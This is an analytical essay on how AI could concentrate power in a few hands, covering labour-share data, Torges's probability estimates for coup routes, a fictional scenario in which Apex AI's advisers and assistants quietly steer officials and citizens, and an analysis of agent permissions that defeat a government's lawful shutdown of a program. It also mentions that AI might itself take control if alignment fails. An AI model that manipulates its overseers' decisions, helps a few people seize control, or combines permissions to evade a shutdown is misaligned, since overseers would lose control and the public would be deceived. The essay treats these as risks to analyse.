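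Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that labour's share of US GDP had stayed near 60% for over a century. The business figures, which use a different measure, don't look stable. A chart in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) shows labour's share falling from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, and it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Probably three-quarters or more of the fall therefore happened before useful chatbots existed.

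Economists have other explanations for a decline this long. GDN Online (2026) mentions weaker unions, the move of well-paid manufacturing jobs overseas and, more recently, automation and possibly AI. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Audoly, Guerin and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that the fall since the pandemic resembles earlier ones. Audoly told S&P Global (2026) that the share seems to be falling across all industries. If AI were the main cause, the fall would probably be much larger in industries that use it heavily, such as software, than in those that barely use it.

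The bureau's own figures also suggest that AI is not replacing workers on a large scale. If it were, hours worked should be falling and output per hour should be rising unusually fast. Instead, hours worked outside farming rose by 0.2% over the year to the second quarter, and output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since late 2019, the same as its average since 1947.

Rising prices better explain the latest drop in the labour share, which is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price. In the second quarter, businesses raised prices at an annual rate of 7.4%, while their labour costs per unit rose at a rate of only 1.2%. That gap alone cuts the share by about 1.5% in three months, which is roughly the fall from 53.7% to 52.8%.

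Still, the recent fall in workers' share of income may be unusual. Before 2000, low unemployment usually helped workers win a larger share. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, econjared points out that the share has recently fallen despite low unemployment, even after adjusting for measurement problems. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and might even be adding jobs. But he also saw signs that it was replacing some younger and less experienced workers, the group Drago and Laine expect AI to replace first.

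None of these figures measures people's ability to refuse. For example, the engineers who could halt a power grid earn a tiny fraction of national income. The business series also leaves out general government, so it omits the soldiers and officials whose refusal matters most in a coup. And it doesn't separate the income of AI companies from that of landlords or oil firms, which is why Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately. Even rising wages wouldn't be very reassuring, because in their simplified model wages grow for a while and then collapse before AI has taken over all the work.

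Tax revenue is a more direct measure of how much a state depends on its people. In fiscal year 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provided about 84% of US federal revenue, and corporate income taxes about 11%. Some individual income tax is paid on investment gains rather than wages, but by this measure the United States is still far from being a rentier state.

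## Routes to control by a few people, and estimates of how likely they are

A leader who can do without most soldiers and officials still has to get control of the strongest AI, stop anyone from taking it back, and extend that control beyond one country. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter, estimates the probability of each way this could happen. He thinks there is about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

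### What the 23% covers

The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives by the end of the century, and that developers solve the alignment problem in time, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. A reader who doubts either assumption would put the overall chance lower. For example, giving superintelligence an 80% chance, and alignment a 50% chance if superintelligence comes, yields 0.8 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 9%. The lower figure isn't very reassuring, because the AI itself might take control if alignment fails.

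Torges counts a group as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. A group would still count if it set the goals of the AI systems that run everything and then stepped back. A president who rigs an election doesn't count if the army or another country could still remove him. The limit of 25 people covers the whole coalition, and Torges says his estimates would be lower for a group of fewer than five.

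The other 77% includes worlds in which 200 officials rule permanently, and worlds in which people lose influence without anyone deliberately seizing it, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. It is therefore not the chance that power stays widely shared. Torges leaves out terrorist groups, individual military officers and international organisations because he thinks they are less likely to succeed. Including them might raise the total to around 25%.

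### Who could do it, and what stands in their way

Torges considers three kinds of leader who could act alone or together: the head of the most advanced autocracy, the head of the most advanced democracy, and the chiefs of frontier AI companies. Torges takes many of the mechanisms from the report on coups by Davidson and colleagues, and adds a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states.

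The table shows four of the main routes. Torges names the obstacles facing the autocrat and the company chief, and the events of 2026 suggest those facing the two alliances.

| Route | How it could work | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies | Its leader gets AI capable of taking over the world before any other country does | Autocracies are behind in most respects, and the leaders can respond with export controls, better security, cyberattacks or more investment |
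| A democratic leader teams up with a leading AI company | The leader brings the army and the law, and the company brings the models | Judges, legislators, rival labs and the company's own staff can refuse or object |
| A company chief acts without the government | The company uses AI that nobody else has | Its government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it |
| The leaders of the most powerful states make a deal | They share control instead of fighting over it | Each has to trust the others not to cheat |

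Torges considers the autocracy and the alliance between a democratic leader and a company the two most likely routes. He puts the probability of the autocracy route at 2–10%. An autocracy's leader already commands the army, faces few checks at home and could fairly easily take charge of domestic AI developers, so the hard part is catching up in AI. To do that, the autocracy could steal model weights, sabotage competitors, try a different technical approach, adopt AI faster throughout its government or spend more.

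Torges says that how far an autocracy has to catch up depends on the measure. China, for example, trails by only a few months in open-weight models but by a wide margin in computing power. Torges thinks autocracies have better odds if superintelligence takes longer to arrive, because factories and state capacity would then matter more. Autocracies also tend to have higher savings rates and fewer regulatory barriers to building.

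Routes led by a company chief add up to only about 8%, so most of the risk involves a head of government. The 8% seems to exclude the alliance with a democratic leader, because Torges attributes the low figure to the difficulty of getting past the government. If so, it understates how often company chiefs would share control. If the alliance had a 6% chance, the middle of the range for the autocracy, company chiefs would share control in 14 of the 23 percentage points, though they would need a president's help in 6 of those.

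### Why a company has to get past its own government

A company chief who wants to misuse a lab's AI faces an obstacle that a president doesn't, because the president could shut the lab down. If a chief has a 20% chance of getting sole control of decisive AI, and a 25% chance of then getting past the government, the combined chance is 5%. The June order against Anthropic shows how quickly a government can act, and Anthropic complied.

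This obstacle works only if officials notice what the company is doing and can still stop it. Neither condition holds in Cotra's scenario, in which one company outmatches its own state, because takeoff is fast and the company keeps its AI to itself.

Officials could also lose the ability to stop AI without anyone planning it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a government that has declared some control over important computing to be essential, such as the ability to shut down a dangerous program. That control then fails and the government cannot restore it on its own, even though officials still have their legal powers and the government may own the chips.

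Sahoo and Shenk analyze an imaginary system run by five AI agents, each approved for a narrow job. The government has lawfully ordered a program to stop, and under normal starting conditions no single agent can restart it. But of the 31 possible groups of agents (counting single agents as groups), 10 have the combined permissions to restart it. An inspector who checked the agents one at a time would miss this. Similarly, if one bank clerk can add new suppliers and another can approve invoices, they can together steal money that neither could steal alone.

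The evidence here is thin, because Sahoo and Shenk analysed one made-up system by hand and ran no experiment. Their agents follow fixed rules and don't learn or plan. The analysis therefore can't show how often such failures would happen or whether anyone would gain politically from them. Still, Sahoo and Shenk usefully distinguish AI that nobody controls from AI that the wrong people control. The agents could still fully obey a cloud company or a political faction after the lawful government had lost control of them. If a company's agents ran the government's off switch, the main obstacle to the company routes Torges describes would be much weaker.

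### How guesses become a percentage

Torges bases each range on his gut feeling and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. A common way to make such an estimate is to break a route into steps and multiply their probabilities. Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For example, a leader with sole control of the best AI is much more likely to overcome resistance at home than a leader without it, so using the ordinary chance of overcoming resistance would make the estimate too low.

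In one invented route, a leader decides to seize power (40%), gets sole control of the country's best AI (40%), overcomes resistance at home (50%), and then turns control of the country into control of the world (70%).

| Inputs | Chance that the route succeeds |
|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 50%, 70% | 5.6% |
| Same, but resistance at home is twice as hard to overcome (25%) | 2.8% |
| Every input ten points lower | 2.2% |
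| Every input ten points higher | 12% |

Few people can reliably tell a 40% chance from a 50% chance on questions like these. Yet shifting every guess by ten points gives answers from about 2% to 12%, a slightly wider range than Torges's for the autocracy.

The last step, in which a country gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, matters most for Torges's total because nearly all the routes share it. Torges gives this step about a 70% chance, but he is fairly unsure and says a different number could change the total significantly. If every route depended on it equally, raising it to 90% would raise the total from 23% to about 30%, and lowering it to 30% would cut the total to about 10%. The true change would be somewhat smaller, because one route, a deal between powerful leaders, doesn't depend on one country beating the rest. A reader who expects other countries to copy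 the leader's inventions quickly might well choose 30% for this step.

Torges gets his total by adding up the midpoints of the ranges. Adding is reasonable, since at most one group can end up in permanent control, but using the midpoint of a wide range is debatable. The midpoint of 2% and 10% is 6%, while their geometric mean, which is as many times larger than 2% as it is smaller than 10%, is about 4.5%. If the top of every range were five times the bottom, as it is here, using geometric means would give a total of about 17%. Torges says the total could reasonably be a few percentage points lower because the ranges are so wide.

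Estimating the likelihood of each route separately can also raise the total. In a 1994 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, people gave a 58% chance that a death was from natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, their answers added up to 73%. Something similar could easily happen with estimates for a list of routes to control by a few people.

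The ranking of the routes is a bit more reliable than the total. An error in the 70% would raise or lower most of the routes together, so heads of government would still be ahead of company chiefs. But an error about how easily a company can get past its government could change the ranking. If companies were twice as likely to succeed at this as Torges thinks, the company routes would rise from 8% to 16%, about level with all the others combined. Evidence about what governments can see inside labs, and whether they can shut labs down, would therefore be especially useful.

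Torges also warns against using the percentages alone to decide what to work on. Some outcomes would be much worse than others, and some routes may be easier to block or have fewer people working on them.

### Concentration without a coup

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought and a co-author of the coups report, wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration. It describes three ways that power could end up with a few people:

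- *Power grabs*, in which someone uses AI to seize an existing institution, such as a government or a leading company.
- *Economic forces*, which could make a few people so rich that they can influence institutions or ignore them.
- *Epistemic interference*, meaning damage to most people's ability to understand what is happening and act together in their own interests.

Each route can help the others. Rich people can buy political influence, a captured government can hand out wealth and control information, and a confused public is less likely to object to either. Experts consulted by 80,000 Hours disagree about which route matters most.

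In the profile's made-up scenario, the US government responds to Chinese competition by merging all American AI development into one secret project. A council of officials and lab executives runs it, and the fictional company Apex AI gets three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue.

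The president then proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, so the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens who ask their AI assistants about the merger hear that it serves the national interest, but those assistants are mostly weaker versions of Apex or Paradox models. By 2035, the executives could take over the council, but they already get the decisions they want.

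Elections could continue even as a few people gained control. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar describes voters choosing whichever candidate offers them the best material benefits while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. She said today's checks and balances "evolved over many centuries to work at human speeds" and might not carry over to AI.

This scenario doesn't fit neatly into any of Torges's categories. The Apex executives might well meet his definition of control, and they acted on purpose, but nobody could identify the day they took over. The scenario also makes probabilities harder to estimate. If wealth makes a power grab easier and a successful grab brings more wealth, a model that treats the two as independent will underestimate the chance of both.

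The least convincing part of the scenario is how few people can check Apex's advice. A president today who distrusted one lab's economic forecast could ask another lab, or a few economists with an open-weight model. In the scenario, the government had already merged the labs, and the better models all came from two companies with the same goal. The merger therefore caused much of the harm before Apex's subtle nudges began. The economic part is also a long way off, since the US government still gets most of its revenue from income and payroll taxes.

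Hadshar doesn't treat the outcome as inevitable, noting that seizing one institution wouldn't be enough because no institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government. Hadshar also suggests that an intelligence explosion might fizzle out and let others catch up, or that AI might make direct democracy easier by combining the preferences of millions of people.

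### What 272 experts thought

A larger group can at least show whether one forecaster's worry is unusual. Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and the later rounds help clear up misunderstandings. But discussion can't supply evidence that nobody in the group has.

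For each risk, the experts assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments carried on as usual and one in which they adopted practical safety measures. In the business-as-usual scenario, power centralisation was among the top five risks, behind dangerous AI capabilities, the race between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks.

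Even with practical measures in place, the experts gave power centralisation more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They also put four other risks above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The race between developers was no longer above 10%.

These numbers can't be used to confirm or refute Torges's 23%, because they cover different outcomes and a shorter period. The Delphi study counts mass deaths, losses above $100 billion, and civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy as catastrophes. A monopoly that cost customers more than $100 billion would therefore count, even though it would leave nobody in permanent control. Torges's estimate covers the rest of the century, while the experts' covers about five years.

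The experts may also have set their probabilities too high. Even with practical measures in place, they gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be about 71% or more (1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 0.71). The risks clearly overlap, so the experts' answers imply a lower figure. Even a high figure wouldn't be absurd, since a bad hurricane can also do $100 billion of damage. But the experts probably didn't consider the combined chance when they rated the risks one by one.

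Small changes in wording can greatly change the results of surveys like this. 80,000 Hours mentions another survey in which top AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but all human occupations only by 2116, even though the two questions sound almost the same. Saeri and colleagues accept that small changes to their scale could move some risks above or below 10%. They describe the percentages as summaries of what the experts believe, not as measured frequencies.

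The ranking is probably more informative than the percentages, because the experts used the same scale for every risk. It suggests that concern about power centralisation is fairly common among people who study AI risks, and that many of them doubt ordinary safety measures would be enough.

The experts also thought that AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies had the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks. That is sensible for cyberattacks and faulty models, but for power centralisation it means relying on company chiefs and heads of government, whom Torges considers the most likely to end up in control, to limit their own power.

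## Elections, courts, rivals and slow adoption as limits on the few

Company chiefs and heads of government may not want to limit their own power, but voters, judges, state officials and rival firms can sometimes do it for them. Some of these checks take years, and others are easy to evade. Organisations that are slow to adopt new technology also limit that power, mostly without meaning to.

### What AI money bought in the midterms

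Voters can remove a president or a legislator, but only on fixed dates. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that Democrats won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to their 44, with a few races still undecided.

People with money in AI tried to influence the result through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two main networks disagreed about regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future as wanting light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which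 has significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards.

Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, puts total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million. The industry side spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stricter rules or opposed the AI companies spent $44.4 million. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered. Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. A third set of groups campaigned against ten candidates, all of whom lost. Most of the ten were Republicans running in a terrible year for their party, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the spending from that of the national swing.

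A Democratic primary in New York in June is a better test, because every candidate belonged to the same party. Leading the Future, the industry network, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had similar views and also campaigned on AI safety.

After that the networks became much more careful. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Sledge describes their original plan as a copy of the cryptocurrency companies' 2024 strategy of building a huge fund and punishing candidates who favoured regulation. The strategy works by frightening politicians who are never targeted, so a few public failures can badly weaken it.

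The labs could easily afford to try again, since Anthropic alone took in $72.3 million about every ten hours in the third quarter of 2026. Unpopularity limited them more than lack of money did. AI may also get less attention from voters in another year.

It isn't clear how much voters were thinking about AI in this election. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But about nine in ten said corruption was a major factor, so voters seem to have applied that label freely. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

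Voters went against data centres in 40 of those 41 ballot measures. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity, according to Hashim. A town can therefore slow a frontier lab without federal approval, though the lab can build elsewhere. Local bans might also protect the leading labs, because a newcomer needs new data centres more than a company that already has them does.

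### What Congress can do against a veto

Trump's public response on election night was one word, "VETO", according to Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026). He has also promised to work with Democrats, according to Landers's *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* (2026). Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need five Republicans to pass them there.

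Observers disagree about what AI legislation will pass. Hashim expects a law within months that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Hashim thinks the Republican defeat will make more Republicans willing to defy Trump, and that Trump might sign the law anyway. Morrison Foerster considers comprehensive legislation unlikely. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different kinds of Democrat won, with little consensus among them.

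Trump has changed his position on AI safety before. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that he dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in the same month that he signed the accord with the labs. But Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. A bill that Trump can present as his own idea probably has the best chance of passing, which gives him a lot of say over what it contains.

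Some powers need no signature:

| Who | What they can stop without the president's agreement | How soon | What would disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority in either house | New federal spending | At the next funding deadline | A president who spends anyway, or a project that earns its own money |
| Committee chairs | Secrecy about dealings between labs and officials | Weeks if a company cooperates, years if it fights | Claims of presidential privilege |
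| A Senate majority | Appointments of senior officials and judges | As soon as the president nominates someone | Heavy use of acting officials |
| Federal judges | Unlawful orders | Days for a temporary halt, months or years for a final ruling | Officials who ignore the court |
| State prosecutors and judges | Conduct that breaks state law | Months or years | A federal law that overrides state law |

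Congressional committees will act first, after the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the inquiries that Democrats have promised. The incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, wants a wide-ranging investigation of the chip company Nvidia and the Commerce Department. WilmerHale also expects questions about how the Pentagon's relationships with frontier labs have affected its purchases. These inquiries address the third of the five claims, the dependence between labs and government, much of which has developed in private meetings.

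Congress can legally demand documents or testimony with a subpoena, but enforcing one can be difficult. If someone refuses to comply, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the president controls that department. Congress can also sue, but that is slow. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021. Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026) also reports that the Justice Department has argued in a memo that some of a president's communications with private parties could be off limits to Congress. If courts accept that argument, Trump's conversations with the heads of the labs would be among the hardest for Congress to examine.

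Company executives still have a reason to cooperate with Congress. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge, so if an executive defied Congress in 2027, a new administration could still charge them in 2029, unless Trump had pardoned them.

### Courts and states

Federal judges keep their jobs for life, so a president can't dismiss one who rules against him. But judges have to wait for somebody to sue, and they depend on officials to carry out their rulings. They can also disagree with each other, as they did in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Even when a court finds that a company broke the law, it may choose a mild remedy. A federal court found in 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market, but Lau and colleagues report that a judge declined in September 2026 to break up that business.

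State governments are harder for a president to control. He can't fire a governor, pardon a state crime or cancel a state law by executive order. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, found that six months after Trump had warned states not to regulate AI, they were increasingly doing so, including with rules on what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Republican-led Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. If it won, one state would be restraining a lab whose president is a major political donor, against the wishes of a Republican White House.

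Congress could remove the states' check on the labs by passing a national law that overrides state laws, which is what Leading the Future wants. Even a law stricter than any the states have passed could leave fewer people able to stop the labs, because a company would only need to win over one regulator.

### When rivals block a winner and when they join

Powerful people often resist anyone about to become more powerful than them. OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposite sides in the midterms, so candidates who angered one camp could get money from the other. Suppliers, cloud companies and other labs would all lose bargaining power if one lab no longer needed them.

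Rivals sometimes give up and join the leader instead of opposing it. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states tend to side with the weaker party, because a dominant state could threaten their survival. Politicians competing for their party's leadership, he wrote, tend to back the likely winner, because losing is much less dangerous for them and the winner has jobs to hand out.

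Companies can quickly switch from resisting a would-be winner to joining it. Suppose a company keeps a business worth 100 if it resists and the would-be winner fails, gets nothing if it resists and loses, and gets 30 if it joins now. It should resist as long as it thinks resistance has more than a 30% chance of success. But that chance depends on how many others resist, so if a few important companies defect, the rest could follow, even if all of them together could have won.

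Rivals who join a coup usually benefit because the winners need supporters afterwards. In the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, the new rulers could replace their supporters with AI and might never deliver the rewards they promised. This gives rivals an unusually strong reason to resist early if they see the coup coming, but an executive who thinks he is just signing another supply contract probably won't recognize it.

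Investors can react fastest. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, reports a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares in the days after the midterms. Labs that need outside money have to take such sell-offs into account. But investors sell when they expect lower profits, and an attempt to dominate an industry could raise expected profits, so they would be more likely to buy shares in the winner than to block it.

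Ordinary politics can also produce unlikely alliances against the few. In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) describes the AI backlash as uniting people who agree on almost nothing else. Such a coalition can stop a data centre much more easily than it can agree on a law.

### Slow adoption

All these people do better if AI changes society slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that it will. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change limits its effects more than the quality of the models does. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years.

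Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform, and they ask which bottlenecks are worth removing. They reject the view that superintelligence will sweep institutional obstacles aside, which they say is held by many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. They also reject treating today's institutions as fixed and trying to protect them from disruption.

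The argument about slow adoption builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. Electricity is a good precedent. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and only about half by 1920. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings before the motors were much use.

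Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and tasks without them. The recent results in mathematics fit this pattern, since a computer can check a proof. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed also fits, because it covers well-specified tasks.

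If AI is adopted slowly, a president couldn't replace most officials and soldiers with it within one term. The government would have to buy the systems, test them, connect them to old databases and work out who is responsible when they fail. Voters would see the effects before the replacement was complete.

But some organisations adopt AI much faster than others. A frontier lab can use a new model the day it finishes training, while a ministry might need a year to approve one. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every four months, the lab's newest model can by then finish tasks eight times as long as the ministry's can. Slow adoption would then widen the gap between the lab and the people who are supposed to oversee it. A leader could also concentrate adoption on the few jobs that matter most for staying in power, such as surveillance, and leave hospitals and schools as they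 are. Hackers can also use models without waiting for the rest of society to adopt them.

Slow adoption is a much better argument against a sudden transformation of the whole economy than against a small group gaining a lot of power within it.

### How the chance to restrain AI could shrink

Delay can also leave a government unable to act. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of advanced AI, makes this case in *The Closing Window*. If governments decided that frontier AI had become too dangerous, the most practical way to stop it would be to ban training above a certain amount of compute and inspect the data centres. That works only if inspectors can find the chips and dangerous training still needs a lot of them.

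Barnett lists 15 developments that would make such restraint harder. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. He considers the growing influence of AI companies reversible, and the midterms arguably support that rating. The almost irreversible developments include better training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. Once such a model exists, no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

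Better training methods could fairly soon let labs train dangerous models on clusters too small for inspectors to find reliably. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors can reliably find only clusters of 1,000 chips or more. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 every year, a lab could train the model on 1,000 chips after a little over four years. If it falls by a factor of 60 every year, the upper end of the range Barnett cites, a lab could do so in about 14 months, before the next presidential election.

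He also thinks nobody will be able to identify the point of no return in advance, because researchers can't yet measure how capable a model must be to set off dangerous progress. He therefore recommends acting early. This is reasonable for precautions that impose little burden, but the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction at any time, and a head of state who wanted control over AI could easily use it.

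Kapoor and colleagues could be right about the pace of AI's effects and Barnett about the pace at which governments lose control, because training can get cheaper even if hospitals don't adopt AI. Slow adoption would help in one way, by delaying society's dependence on AI. Barnett worries that a society that depends on AI will refuse to restrain it.

Restraining AI and spreading power are harder to reconcile. Cheap training and widely owned chips close Barnett's window for restraining AI, but they also stop a few labs from keeping advanced AI to themselves. He would rather keep chips in a few large data centres and let everyone else rent access. Governments could then stop a lab more easily, and so could the companies that own the data centres.

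### Three older cases

Private companies and secret projects have held extraordinary power before:

| Case | How long it lasted | What ended it | Who held the power next |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company rule in India | About a century, from 1757 to 1858 | Growing control by Parliament, then a rebellion | The British government |
| Standard Oil's dominance of American refining | About 30 years, to 1911 | New oilfields and rivals, then the Supreme Court | 34 companies, at first with the same shareholders |
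| Secrecy of the Manhattan Project | Three years, to 1945 | The US government's use of the bomb | American presidents |
| The American monopoly on the bomb | Four years, to 1949 | Soviet research and spying | American and Soviet leaders |

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which had its own army in the early nineteenth century. It says they lack the Company's economic and military strength but have greater cultural and political influence.

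Parliament reduced the East India Company's power step by step, even though many of its members owned Company shares. The Company's charter came up for renewal every twenty years, and Parliament used the renewals to strip it of privileges, including its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and the rest of its trade in 1833. No frontier lab has a charter that expires. In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the British government took over the following year, though Indians had to wait until 1947 for independence. The rebellion would be the most reassuring part of the comparison with AI labs, but it is also where the comparison is weakest, because an army of machines would not have rebelled.

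Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880. By 1911 its share had fallen to roughly 65%, largely because companies such as Gulf and Texaco had grown up around new oilfields, so competition had already weakened its monopoly considerably before the Supreme Court ordered the break-up. The federal lawsuit took four and a half years, which was tolerable because refineries stayed useful for decades. At the four-month pace, AI would go through more than 13 doublings in that time, and the industry described in the lawsuit might no longer exist when the court ruled.

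The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the closest precedent for a secret partnership between experts and a head of state. More than 100,000 people worked on it, but few knew what it was for. As a senator, Harry Truman agreed in 1943 to drop his questions about its spending, and he learned what it was making only when he became president in April 1945. Stalin already knew from spies inside the project. The secrecy worked much better against legislators who might have checked the project than against the foreign rival it was supposed to keep out.

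The US monopoly on nuclear weapons gave the country less power than one might expect. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite having none. *Silicon Sovereigns*, drawing on the historian Waqar Zaidi's work, recounts how plans to put atomic energy under international control failed. Other countries eventually got the bomb, but within the United States the power to use it stayed with the president, who can still order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

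Labs can't hide as well as the Manhattan Project did, because they need customers and publicity. They can still hide a model they use only internally. A lead in AI might be worth more than a lead in nuclear weapons. The bomb was useful for little except threats and destruction, and it couldn't help design the next one. A lab four years ahead in AI could use its AI for research, business, hacking and persuasion from the first day.

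## Proposals for dividing or pooling control of frontier AI

Plans in the 1940s to put atomic energy under international control failed. Since 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had the weaker role of sending inspectors to check that countries aren't secretly using nuclear material for weapons. Sam Altman wants something similar for AI. Others would merge the frontier labs into one project, or keep them separate and restrict what each can do.

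### Altman's three endgames

In mid-October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing superintelligence safely. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* broke the story, and 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, relays its details:

- *An international inspectorate.* An agency like the IAEA would enforce safety standards.
- *Merged labs.* Altman called this the "Demis plan", after an idea Demis Hassabis put forward about ten years ago. The main labs would merge or pool their results in a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, which would supply new models to the countries taking part.
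- *One dominant firm.* The first company whose AI can improve itself would use its new wealth to deprive everyone else of computing power. Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Altman favours the inspectorate. "Obviously I think that one's terrible," he said of the option in which one firm dominates, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). Some employees took the label as a dig at Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has links to some of its core members. It is a bit unfair to Yudkowsky, who now campaigns for an international ban on building superintelligence.

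Altman has wanted an inspectorate since at least May 2023, when he and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an agency that could inspect systems, require audits and track computing power and energy use. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) explains that developers could continue their research, but would have to accept inspections and safety limits once a model reached a certain capability. This would weaken two of the five claims, since labs would have fewer secrets and face a new check, but it wouldn't increase the number of labs.

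Nuclear inspectors have an easier job than AI inspectors would. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is hard to make and can be weighed. AI chips are also hard to make and can be counted, but a chip training a dangerous model looks just like one running a chatbot, so inspectors would need to know what it was computing. The IAEA also can't force a country to cooperate. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002 and tested a bomb in October 2006. At the four-month doubling pace, AI capability would double more than eleven times in that period.

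Altman told his staff that OpenAI had to decide within a year which path to support, but must not fall behind in the meantime. Less than a month earlier, he had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The two statements are compatible if he meant that all the labs would slow down together, but none will slow down if each waits for the others.

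### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the case for merging the labs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

The best argument for a single project is that separate labs race each other and may neglect safety. Each additional lab also adds risk. If three labs each had an independent 10% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one did would be 27%. The true figure would be lower, because labs use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes. A single project would also have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best security.

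Forethought finds the racing and security arguments for a single project weaker than they look. Regulation could restrain the race without merging the labs, and competition gives labs a reason to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. A single project would be a more tempting target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks. The government could also help several labs protect themselves.

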